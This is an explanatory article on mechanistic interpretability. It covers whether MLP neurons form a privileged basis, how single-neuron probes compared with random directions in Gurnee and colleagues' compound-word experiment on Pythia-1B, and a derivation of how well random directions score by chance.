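# Testing whether neurons are special directions: single-neuron classifiers against random projections

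## Neurons, directions and privileged bases

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. The most convenient thing to study is a single neuron, which is one number in such a list. Some neurons seem to have a plain meaning. For example, a neuron's value might be high when the text is Python code and low otherwise. But a weighted mixture of many neurons could encode a property just as well, and there are infinitely many such mixtures. One way to test whether neurons are special is to compare how well single neurons and random mixtures of neurons predict a property of the input. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

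### The MLP layer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix W₁ and adds a bias b₁. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, one entry at a time, and finally multiplies by a second matrix W₂ and adds a second bias:

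a = σ(W₁x + b₁),  output = W₂a + b₂

The entries of W₁x + b₁ are the pre-activations. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The models that Gurnee and colleagues studied use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

The vector a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) has one entry per neuron. In the strict sense that Gurnee and colleagues adopt, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations immediately after an elementwise nonlinearity. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as x has entries.

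A direction is a list of n weights v₁, …, vₙ. Its value for an input is the weighted sum v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ. If three neurons have activations (0.2, 3, 0) and the weights are (0.5, −1, 2), the direction's value is 0.1 − 3 + 0 = −2.9. A single neuron is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. The n single-neuron directions make up the neuron basis. Any other n directions whose values together determine the whole vector a also form a basis, and in linear algebra no basis is better than another.

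A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "this text is French". The field has no agreed definition, and this one relies on what humans find recognisable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the view that networks represent features linearly: each feature has a fixed vector, and an active feature adds a multiple of that vector to the activations. Directions matter on this view because they correspond to features, and the question about neurons is whether the feature vectors point along the neuron axes or somewhere in between.

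### Why the nonlinearity singles out the neurons

Without σ and the biases, the layer computes W₂W₁x. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) uses this case to illustrate a symmetry. Multiplying W₁ by any rotation O and W₂ by the inverse rotation gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. The outputs stay the same, but each neuron now carries a different mixture of the original neurons' activations. A "French neuron" found in such a network would be an accident of how the weights are written down, since a rotated network that computes the same function has no such neuron.

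With ReLU back in place, W₂ can't always undo the rotation, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose two inputs have pre-activations (1, 3) and (0, 4). ReLU leaves both unchanged, so W₂ receives two different vectors. Rotating the pre-activations by 45 degrees turns (z₁, z₂) into ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2), so the first input becomes (−1.41, 2.83) and the second (−2.83, 2.83). In a linear layer, the inverse rotation would recover (1, 3) and (0, 4). But ReLU sets both negative entries to zero, so both inputs reach W₂ as (0, 2.83), and no choice of W₂ can produce different outputs for them.

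In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible matrices A can pass through an activation function σ, meaning that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for some matrix B and every z. If σ is the identity, every invertible matrix qualifies. For ReLU, A can only shuffle the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For the sigmoid function, A can only shuffle them. They also proved that, for ReLU, the neuron axes are the only finite set of lines that all the permitted matrices map onto itself. So one could recover the axes from the activation function alone, without any data or trained weights.

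The preceding argument concerns a rotation *before* the nonlinearity. Rotating a after σ need not change the network's output, because the next operation is linear and W₂ can absorb the inverse rotation. The activations therefore hold the same information in every basis, and a classifier that can weight all the neurons freely can in principle do equally well in each. The neurons differ from other directions only in being the coordinates on which σ acted.

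A privileged basis is one that the architecture or the training makes special in this way. Both groups checked on small image classifiers that rotations damage trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, transformed the pre-activations of one layer, froze everything up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random shuffles with rescaling. Brown and colleagues rotated one layer after another in a network with 92% accuracy and retrained the remaining layers each time. Retraining did not repair the damage, and error rose about as much as if the rotated layers had never been trained.

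The evidence does not establish that there is one correct set of neurons for a task. Brown and colleagues also matched the neurons of separately trained networks as well as they could, and found that the match did not improve with width. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched *less* well than two untrained ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), however, reports that across a range of networks, the neuron axes line up with one another better than chance. The first comparison is against untrained networks and the second against randomly rotated representations, so the two results may well be compatible. Either way, a privileged basis only requires that the axes matter within a given network.

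### The residual stream

The vectors that pass between a transformer's layers are a different case, because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on them directly. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and each later layer takes its input from that total through a matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, as in the linear case, one can rotate the stream and every matrix that touches it to match without changing the model's behavior. The architecture therefore gives no reason for a particular coordinate of the stream to be meaningful, which is why Gurnee and colleagues do not call these coordinates neurons.

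Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model in which 20 to 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 residual coordinates reached extreme values. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, those extremes should have spread over all the coordinates. Yet rotating the whole model barely changed its loss, so the finished model did not depend on the special coordinates. By elimination, they provisionally attributed the extremes to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training a 12-million-parameter model twice, with different algorithms. Their measure of outliers climbed past 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred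 coordinates. This is one tiny model trained on children's stories, but the contrast is hard to explain unless Adam is the cause.

Training can thus privilege a basis that the architecture does not. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds privileged axes in the residual streams of language models, though they are much further from the best possible alignment than those of convolutional image networks. It suggests testing whether privileged MLP neurons are the source of these axes. The argument for a privileged basis is simpler for MLP neurons, because σ is part of the architecture.

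### A reason to align, without a guarantee

Features should tend to align with a privileged basis because each neuron has its own nonlinearity. With a negative bias, a ReLU neuron stays at zero until the evidence for its feature passes a threshold, which filters out weak noise. Two features that share a neuron also share its threshold, and each interferes with the other. So if features need to vary independently, the network works better, other things being equal, when each has its own neuron.

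Elhage and colleagues explained in 2021 why MLP neurons ought to be easy to interpret, but reported that in practice most were not. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way into the model that respond to clusters of short phrases. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) adds that activations may align with the neuron axes or *anti*-align with them, since a broken symmetry alone does not determine which will happen.

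*Toy Models of Superposition* includes a small experiment in which neurons represented single features in some settings and were shared between features in others. The network had to pass ten features of decreasing importance through five ReLU neurons and reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues varied how often each feature was active, trained 1,000 networks for each setting they showed, and kept the best. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. Somewhere between 20% and 50%, the three most important features kept their own neurons while the next three shared two. Between 5% and 8%, eight features shared all five neurons. Below about 4%, each of the ten features was represented by a different pair of neurons, which used all ten possible pairs. The neuron basis was equally privileged throughout, but rarer features were less often active at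 the same time, so they could share neurons with less interference.

(The experiment has a weakness that its designers acknowledge. The hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this task, and the network evades it when it can. How far the pattern carries over to real models is unclear.)

### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and distributed representations

People often use the terms superposition, polysemanticity and distributed representation interchangeably, which causes much of the difficulty in reading the neuron test. Superposition is the representation of more features than the layer has dimensions. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. A distributed representation encodes a feature by a combination of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues note that one can establish polysemanticity by looking at a single neuron and distributed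 representation by looking at a single feature, whereas superposition is a claim about the whole layer and requires counting its features to compare them with its dimensions.

Two neurons suffice to pull the terms apart. Let the features be "French" and "Python code", each present or absent. In an aligned code, the first neuron is 1 for French and the second is 1 for Python. Now turn that code by 45 degrees, stretch it a little, and let the second neuron rest at 1 so that nothing goes negative:

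| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| French only | 1 | 2 |
| Python only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, and each feature is distributed over two neurons. But there is no superposition, because there are two features and two dimensions. Both features can be recovered exactly: (a₁ + a₂ − 1)/2 is 1 when French is present and 0 when it is absent, and (a₁ − a₂ + 1)/2 does the same for Python. The features are hard to tell apart when the neurons are inspected one at a time, but a change of basis separates them completely.

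Superposition is harder to remove. If a third feature, "legal text", raises neuron 1 by 1, then legal text alone gives (1, 1), and the two formulas give 0.5 for both French and Python, though neither is present. A threshold at 0.75 removes these false alarms. It doesn't help when the input is both French and Python, because that gives (2, 1), the same activations as legal text at double strength. This ambiguity may do the network little harm if French and Python rarely occur together, but no rotation will make three features independent in two dimensions.

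Superposition always produces some polysemantic neurons, because there are more features than neurons. It does not have to produce distributed representations in the ordinary sense. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The network represents 200 features, each in a single neuron, and can use context to distinguish between the two features that share a neuron.

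A feature may also look distributed because of composition, in which a broad or complex feature is built from simpler features that each have their own neuron. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that composition and superposition are competing ways to use the same space. In one of his examples, a layer has one neuron for red circles, another for red squares, and so on for every pair of colour and shape. The sum of the "red" neurons predicts redness perfectly, but Olah would not say that this layer has a "red" feature, because the grouping comes from the person who chose the label "red".

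### Probes, and the question to be tested

To find features in a real layer, researchers train probes. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations a and answers yes or no depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. Researchers train it on labelled texts, such as French and not French, by choosing the weights and threshold that best separate the two groups. A dense probe may use every neuron in the layer, while a *k*-sparse probe may use at most *k* of them. With *k* = 1 it becomes a single-neuron probe, which is little more than a threshold on one activation. The score that matters is the one on examples held out from training, because with thousands of neurons and a limited number of texts, some neuron will fit the training labels by luck, and that fit does not usually carry over to new texts.

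Single-neuron probes give different results on the two codes above. In the aligned code, one neuron identifies French without error. In the rotated code, the best threshold on either neuron is right for only three of the four kinds of input, while the mixture a₁ + a₂ is right for all four. The test has to use one direction at a time because a dense probe would score perfectly on both codes and so couldn't distinguish them.

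Real layers have thousands of neurons, and nobody knows beforehand which mixture to try. The evidence on individual neurons is mixed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grant that concepts need not align with neurons, but find that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. It therefore helps to compare neurons with chance, by testing whether one neuron predicts a feature better than an arbitrary mixture of neurons does. Gurnee and colleagues ran this comparison on two-word phrases such as "social security".

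## How the comparison is run

Two-word phrases are a hard test for single neurons. "Social security" consists of two tokens, and neither has the meaning of the pair. Gurnee and colleagues took up the hypothesis that a main function of a model's early layers is to combine such tokens into meaningful units. There are far more useful phrases than neurons, and a given token can complete only one two-word phrase at a time, so phrases can share neurons with little interference. One would therefore expect the early layers to spread each phrase over several neurons. Detecting Python code would have been an easier test, because some models seem to have a single neuron for it.

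### The compound words

Gurnee and colleagues took the thousand most frequent pairs of alphabetic words in the test portion of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They dropped every pair in which one word largely gives away the other. To stay in, a pair XY had to satisfy P(Y | X) < 0.3 and P(X | Y) < 0.3, so that fewer than 30% of the occurrences of either word belong to the pair. From the rest they chose by hand the pairs that mean something quite distinct from either word. This left 21 phrases. Eight come from medicine and biology (side effects, blood pressure, public health, mental health, clinical trials, control group, gene expression and cell lines) and three from mathematics and physics (prime factors, second derivative and magnetic field). Another five belong to law and government: social security, human rights, trial court, third party and federal government. The rest are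 everyday terms, namely credit card, high school, living room, social media and North America. (The hand selection was fairly generous, since "federal government" means about what its words suggest.)

The dataset for each phrase has 2,000 positive examples, which are 24-token passages ending in the phrase. For "social security", the negative examples are 4,000 passages ending in the first word followed by a different second word, such as "social media", and 4,000 ending in the second word after a different first word, such as "national security". The probe receives only the activations at the last token of each passage.

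The negatives rule out the two simplest shortcuts. A neuron that responds to the token "security" in any context will also respond to "national security", and one that responds to whatever comes after "social" will also respond to "social media". To classify well, a neuron has to combine the current token with the one before it.

These counts imply 210,000 passages (21 phrases with 10,000 each), but the paper's summary of its datasets lists 167,959. That number is probably not a misprint, because the same summary gives 4,031,016 tokens, which is exactly 24 × 167,959. It is 41 short of 21 × 8,000, so the summary may count only the negatives, or only an 80% portion reserved for training. Both explanations are guesses, because the paper doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy matters little, because the chance level of the score depends on the share of positives rather than the total,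 and the summary gives that share as 0.20, which agrees with 2,000 in 10,000.

### From activations to scores

Gurnee and colleagues ran the comparison on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI's Pythia family. It has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each. They used layers 1 to 4, counting from 0. They left out layer 0 because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives no information about earlier tokens.

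For one phrase and one layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on every passage and record the 8,192 neuron activations at the last token, after the GELU.
2. Keep these activations as they are for the neuron basis. For a random basis, fill an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix with independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and multiply the activations by it.
3. For each of the 8,192 coordinates, compute the mean over the positives minus the mean over the negatives. Keep the 100 coordinates with the largest difference.
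4. Fit a separate classifier to each of those 100 coordinates.
5. Score the classifiers on held-out passages and report the best 50 scores.
6. Repeat the random version with four more matrices, and average the scores over the five.

In the second step, each column of the matrix is a random direction made up of 8,192 random weights. The matrix has one column per neuron, for a total of about 67 million weights. A Gaussian matrix is invertible with probability 1, so multiplying by it loses no information and only changes which mixtures of neurons the one-coordinate classifiers can use.

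The mixing takes place after the GELU. Gurnee and colleagues probed the activations at this point because only a linear map separates them from the residual stream, so the rest of the network could use a weighted sum of them.

The comparison subtracts the held-out score of the best random directions from that of the best single neurons. This gap is informative only if both were chosen from the same number of candidates. With thousands of candidates, the best one will look good even if none is special, and it will look better the more candidates there are.

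The filter in the third step is a shortcut. Finding the best set of coordinates is hard in general, since there are about 92 billion ways to choose even three neurons out of 8,192. To find the best single neuron, though, a researcher could fit a classifier to each of the 8,192. Filtering by mean difference avoids most of that work, but it can miss a coordinate that has similar means in the two classes and hardly varies within each. The paper is also slightly unclear about the sign of the difference. Its main text describes the absolute difference between the means, while the formula in the appendix keeps the sign and would exclude a neuron that is less active on the phrase.

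The classifier in the fourth step is a logistic regression with one input. It turns the activation a of a single coordinate into a probability,

P(phrase present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wa + b)),

where training sets the two numbers w and b. The answer is yes when the probability exceeds one half, which happens when wa + b is positive. If w is positive, the classifier therefore says yes whenever a exceeds −b/w.

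Gurnee and colleagues trained all their classifiers with balanced class weights. With one positive for every four negatives, an error on a positive counts four times as much as one on a negative. Without this weighting, a weak classifier could keep its training loss low by labeling almost every example negative.

### Precision, recall and F1

The held-out score has to cope with the same imbalance. Plain accuracy would flatter bad classifiers, because one that always says no is right on 80% of the passages. Gurnee and colleagues used the F1 score instead, on the grounds that the positive class matters more. It combines two quantities. Let TP be the number of true positives (passages that contain the phrase and get a yes), FP the number of false positives, and FN the number of false negatives. Then

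precision = TP / (TP + FP),  recall = TP / (TP + FN),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the fraction of the classifier's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the fraction of actual positives that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller of the two. Suppose a neuron's classifier finds 1,800 of 2,000 positives and wrongly labels 600 of 8,000 negatives as positive. Its precision is 1,800/2,400 = 0.75 and its recall is 0.9, so F1 is about 0.82. Its accuracy is higher, at 92%, but labeling every example negative would already give 80%.

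F1 also has a baseline above zero. A classifier that always predicts positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). With p = 0.2, a classifier can therefore reach an F1 of 0.33 on this dataset without using the activations. A classifier that predicts positive or negative with equal probability gets 0.29.

The way the negatives were built gives a second reference point, an F1 of 0.5. If a neuron detects "security" perfectly but has no access to the word before it, its classifier labels as positive all 2,000 positives and also the 4,000 passages that end in "security" preceded by a different word. Precision is then 1/3 and recall is 1, which gives that F1. The same holds for a neuron that only detects a preceding "social". Scores up to 0.5 are therefore not evidence that a neuron responds to the pair.

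Gurnee and colleagues report that all the neurons they found for compound words had higher recall than precision. They took this to mean that a neuron responds to something broader than the phrase, or to several unrelated things. That may be right, but the balanced weights also favor recall over precision. Because they count a missed positive four times as heavily as a false alarm, training lowers the threshold, which raises recall and reduces precision in any coordinate that does not separate the classes cleanly.

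F1 also leaves out true negatives, so its value changes with the share of positive examples. As a check, Gurnee and colleagues computed the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses true and false positives and negatives, and is 0 for uninformative classifiers whatever that share is. They report that the results were largely the same.

### Neurons against random directions

Single neurons scored higher than random directions. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the F1 scores of the top 50 coordinates without printing the values, so readers can only estimate the gap from the chart. They report that usually one to five neurons had notably higher F1 scores than the rest, and that the remaining neurons in the top 50 still had high scores.

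If each phrase were represented only by its own dedicated neuron, the curve would start with one high score and then drop to the background level. The curve would be nearly flat if each phrase were spread evenly over dozens of neurons. The observed curve lies between these cases. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to a pattern in *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which a feature has one main neuron and a tail of less important ones.

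The few top-ranked neurons are better evidence for that picture than the long tail. The task only requires telling a phrase from other phrases that share a word with it, and the surrounding text often helps. For instance, a passage that ends in "blood pressure" is likely to be about medicine, so a coordinate that tracks medical vocabulary will help identify the phrase. Random directions benefit from such cues too, and Gurnee and colleagues think this makes the gap between neurons and random directions smaller than it would be on a harder task. The tail therefore has to be compared with the random curve, because a high F1 for the fiftieth neuron is weak evidence if the fiftieth random direction also does well.

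A high score also doesn't mean that the neuron responds only to the phrase. Many of the neurons distinguished their phrase from the supplied negatives almost perfectly, but when Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations over much more text, they found that these neurons respond to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in a smaller Pythia model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". For "social security", they identified three neurons in the same layer of Pythia-1B that each respond to many other inputs, in some cases more strongly than to "social security". However, the sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from all the other token combinations they observed, because the other inputs that activate one neuron mostly don't activate the other two.

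In a second comparison, Gurnee and colleagues trained *k*-sparse probes, which use *k* coordinates together, for a range of *k* in the neuron basis and in random bases. They measured the logistic loss on held-out data, which for each example is −ln q, where q is the probability the probe gives the correct answer. A probe that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The F1 score would count both answers as correct.

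They wanted such a measure because being on the right side of a threshold may not be enough for the network. If the weakest activation on "social security" is barely stronger than the strongest activation on something else, any later layer that relies on the difference will pick up a lot of noise. Adding neurons can widen that margin long after F1 has stopped improving, so using F1 might undercount the neurons a phrase involves.

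Probes in the neuron basis generally had lower loss than probes in a random basis, though these values, too, are available only as curves. In both bases, the loss at first fell roughly as a power law in the number of coordinates *k*, so each doubling of *k* multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The curve then had a kink, after which more coordinates brought no improvement. Gurnee and colleagues cautiously suggest that the kink may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase.

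The comparison is most informative when *k* is small. At *k* = 8,192 the probe is dense and both bases allow the same classifiers, so the neuron basis loses its advantage. Any remaining difference would come from the training procedure, such as a penalty on large weights.

### Two other baselines in the same paper

Gurnee and colleagues report two more comparisons that involve randomness, and a reader could easily take either for the test above.

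One of them covers all seven models and all ten groups of features, from parts of speech to the occupations of famous people. For each *k*, it subtracts the F1 of a random baseline from the F1 of a probe on *k* selected neurons. To build the baseline, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations by a random matrix with *k* mutually perpendicular columns of length 1, then fitted a classifier to the resulting *k* coordinates.

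At *k* = 1, the neuron probe uses the best of thousands of neurons, while the baseline uses a single random direction with no selection. The neuron should do better even in a network where the neuron axes mean nothing, just as the best of 8,192 random directions should do better than one more random direction. The comparison therefore measures the gain from selecting neurons over projecting the layer at random, but not how much of that gain comes from the neuron axes, because the two probes differ in both selection and basis. The compound-word experiment avoids this problem by also searching for the best random directions.

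The second baseline appears in a comparison of methods for choosing neurons. The methods range from picking neurons at random to an optimisation that, given enough time, can find a provably best choice. For each combination of model and feature, Gurnee and colleagues took the layer with the best held-out F1, then averaged these scores over models and features.

| How the neurons are chosen | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | Seconds |
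|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Largest difference in class means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| Largest weights in a dense probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

At *k* = 1, choosing a neuron by mean difference raises F1 from 0.573 to 0.832. This gain comes from how the neuron is chosen, since the coordinates in the first row are neurons too. The table includes no random mixtures of neurons, so it can't show whether the neuron basis is special. In a random basis, the selected directions would also beat the unselected ones.

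In the table, mean difference does as well as any other method at *k* = 1 and takes a fraction of a second. This supports using it to filter neurons in the compound-word experiment. Nobody ran the same check on random directions, where a different filter might work best. One well-chosen neuron also scores higher than eight random neurons with fitted weights (0.832 against 0.755).

The score of 0.573 for a single random neuron is surprisingly high. A classifier that always predicts yes scores between 0.20 and 0.67, depending on the feature's share of positives, which ranges from 11% to 50%. Weighted by the number of features in each group, its average score is about 0.33. Part of the random neuron's advantage comes from taking the best layer, since a model with 32 layers provides 32 draws. But Gurnee and colleagues conclude that even random neurons contain substantial information about the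 features, and this seems right. Beating the always-yes classifier is therefore very easy, and a fair baseline for the best neuron must also use the activations.

### Newer models

Gurnee and colleagues published their study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. They used an early release of the Pythia models, which EleutherAI has since updated. They tested neurons against selected random directions in only one of the seven model sizes. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026.

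The closest equivalent is *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, which covers 12 models, including Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and two sizes of LLaMA-3.2. For each linguistic feature, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, the procedure finds the coordinate that correlates best with the feature on training data and measures that coordinate's correlation on held-out data. It then repeats both steps after randomly rotating the coordinates. The original coordinates correlate better with the features than the rotated ones do, and the advantage shrinks steadily as the rotation goes from none to full.

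As in the compound-word experiment, both bases get the same search and are scored on new data. This design is cleaner in one respect, because correlation does not depend on a coordinate's scale and the coordinates are not first filtered by mean difference. But it examines the models' hidden representations rather than their MLP neurons, and it uses correlation rather than F1. The comparison makes it more plausible that the 2023 result would hold for newer models, but does not settle whether it does.

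Two other studies from 2026 include random baselines but are less closely related to this comparison. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) counts how many active neurons specialise in small networks trained on synthetic data. For each trained network, it randomises the orientation of the neurons' weights 5,000 times while keeping their overall size fixed. No randomised version had as large a share of specialised neurons as the trained network. Five thousand draws give a much better estimate than five of the range of results chance can produce, but the count comes from the weights and doesn't involve probes or language.

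In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) predicted clinical trial outcomes from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The main method fits a probe to the output of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. When Shen fitted the same kind of probe to neurons or to random directions instead, the share of its inputs that a language model could name fell by roughly half in both cases. This rough figure shows no obvious advantage for neurons over random directions, but it measures how easily the inputs can be named, which is different from how well they predict outcomes.

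Repeating the experiment on a recent model first requires deciding what counts as a neuron. In Pythia, the outputs of the GELU go directly into the final matrix W₂. Llama models have a gated MLP, which computes two vectors, applies the nonlinearity to one of them and multiplies the two entry by entry before W₂. The activations just after the nonlinearity therefore differ from those just before W₂. Arora and colleagues used the activations just before W₂ in their work on Llama 3.1 8B. That seems the better choice for a repeat as well, because W₂ receives only the products.

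## How well random directions do by chance

A gap between neurons and random directions is hard to judge without knowing how well the best random directions score by chance. Gurnee and colleagues measured the curve for random directions, but for a simplified layer it can also be derived in a few steps. Unless credited to a named source, the numbers below are calculated for that simplified layer, not measured in Pythia or any other model.

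### Separation along a direction

Let d be the number of neurons, and let δ be the vector whose entry δⱼ is the mean activation of neuron j on the positives minus its mean on the negatives. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron among examples of the same class, and its other entries record how pairs of neurons vary together. We assume for now that both classes have the same Σ.

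Along a direction with weights w = (w₁, …, w_d), the two class means lie |w·δ| apart, where w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. The standard deviation within a class is √(wᵀΣw). Dividing one by the other gives the separation:

separation = |w·δ| / √(wᵀΣw)

Doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the separation depends only on the direction of w. For a single neuron, it is |δⱼ| divided by that neuron's standard deviation.

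Suppose that each class follows a Gaussian distribution along the direction and that the threshold sits halfway between the two means. Each mean is then half the separation away from the threshold, measured in standard deviations. The classifier is right on the same fraction of both classes,

balanced accuracy = Φ(separation / 2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. Guessing gives 0.5. A separation of 1 gives 0.69, a separation of 2 gives 0.84, and a separation of 4 gives 0.98. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, use a formula of the same form for a linear classifier that has to estimate the class means from data.

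The halfway threshold fits the compound-word experiment. Under these assumptions, logistic regression with balanced class weights also puts its threshold halfway, because the weights make it treat the two classes as equally common.

### A single random direction

We now assume that the neurons vary independently within a class, each with variance 1. The standard deviation along w is then the length of w. We write D for the length of δ, so D² = δ₁² + … + δ_d². A dense probe with ideal weights would reach a separation of D, so D measures how much information the whole layer contains about the feature.

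Draw the d weights of w independently from a standard normal distribution. The sum w·δ is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation D. The length of w hardly varies from one draw to the next: it is close to √d, and for d = 8,192 it typically strays by less than 1%. Therefore

separation ≈ D|z| / √d,

where z is a standard normal variable. The same result has a geometric form, which Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, trace back to Maxwell's work on gases. If one spreads points evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and projects them onto a line, the result is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/d. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are therefore almost always close to perpendicular.

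With 8,192 neurons, √d is about 90.5 and the average |z| is 0.8, so a typical random direction retains less than 1% of D. It picks up the noise of every neuron, while the contributions of δ's entries mostly cancel.

Fan and Fan proved a limiting version of this for a classifier that projects all the data onto one random direction. If D² divided by the number of dimensions tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows, then under some conditions on Σ the error rate tends to one half. They attribute the poor performance to errors in the estimated class means, which add up over many dimensions. These errors are a serious problem in their main application, classifying tumours using thousands of genes and only tens of samples. But they can't be the whole explanation, because a random direction still does little better than guessing in the calculation above, which assumes that the means are known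 exactly.

Estimation error is a minor concern for the compound words. With 2,000 positives and 8,000 negatives, the estimated difference between the means along a fixed direction is off by about 0.025 standard deviations.

### The best of many

But the test searches for the best random directions, those with the largest |z|, rather than using a typical one. Among N independent draws, the largest |z| grows roughly as √(2 ln N). For N = 8,192, this formula gives 4.2, slightly above the exact average of about 4.0. The growth is very slow, so searching a million random directions would raise the average only to about 5.

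So the best random direction in a layer of 8,192 neurons has a separation of about 4D/90.5, or 4.4% of D. This is about five times the separation of a typical random direction, but the best one is still more than 87 degrees from δ.

Cannings and Samworth (2015), in *Random-projection ensemble classification*, use the same kind of search to build classifiers from random projections. They observe that many random projections destroy the class structure in the data, so they draw projections in groups and keep only the one with the lowest estimated error from each group. In their illustration, which has 200 observations in 50 dimensions, the classes are much easier to tell apart in the best of 100 two-dimensional projections than in ordinary ones. Searching helps far more in 50 dimensions than in 8,192. By the formula above, the best of 100 single directions in 50 dimensions would retain nearly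 40% of D.

Random directions do badly in the neuron test, which scores each one separately, but statisticians often use many of them together to compress data. The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which also motivates Cannings and Samworth. According to the lemma, one can map n points linearly into any number of dimensions above 8 ln n / ε² and change each squared distance between them by at most a fraction ε. Random projections provide such a map. For 10,000 passages and ε = 0.5, about 300 random directions are enough, however wide the layer is. The guarantee doesn't apply to any one of those directions alone.

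### How far a feature can spread before the gap closes

When d = N = 8,192 and D = 10, a dense probe would be almost perfect, but the best random direction has a separation of 0.44 and a balanced accuracy of 0.59.

The best neuron's accuracy depends on how the feature is distributed across neurons. A neuron that carries all of δ has a separation of 10 and an error rate below one in a million. If m neurons share δ equally, each has a separation of 10/√m, because the squared separations must still add up to 100.

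To compare these figures with the scores in the experiment, one has to convert them to F1 at 20% positives. Let A be the balanced accuracy. Out of 100 examples, 20 are positive, so there are 20A true positives, 20(1 − A) false negatives and 80(1 − A) false positives. Substituting these into the definition of F1 gives

F1 = 2A / (5 − 3A).

| Direction | Separation | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
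| Best neuron, feature on 1 neuron | 10 | above 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Best neuron, feature spread over 3 | 5.8 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Best neuron, feature spread over 10 | 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Best neuron, feature spread over 100 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Best neuron, feature spread over 512 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Best neuron, feature spread over 8,192 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Best random direction, in every case | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

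The best neuron and the best random direction tie when D/√m equals 4D/√d, which happens at m = d/16 = 512. A feature spread over a hundred neurons could therefore still produce a clear gap, even though none of those neurons would be a good detector by itself.

Real features are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the same reasoning gives a more general condition. If neurons are independent and have equal variance, the best neuron beats the best random direction whenever it accounts for more than 16/8,192, or about 0.2%, of D². This threshold is low, but not every feature would meet it. If neurons were not special, so that δ itself pointed in a random direction, its 8,192 entries would follow the same distribution as the separations of the random directions, and the expected gap between the best neuron and the best random direction would be zero. If the feature were spread perfectly evenly,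 the best neuron would do worse than the best random direction, because all neurons would separate the feature equally well while some random directions would fit δ better than others by chance.

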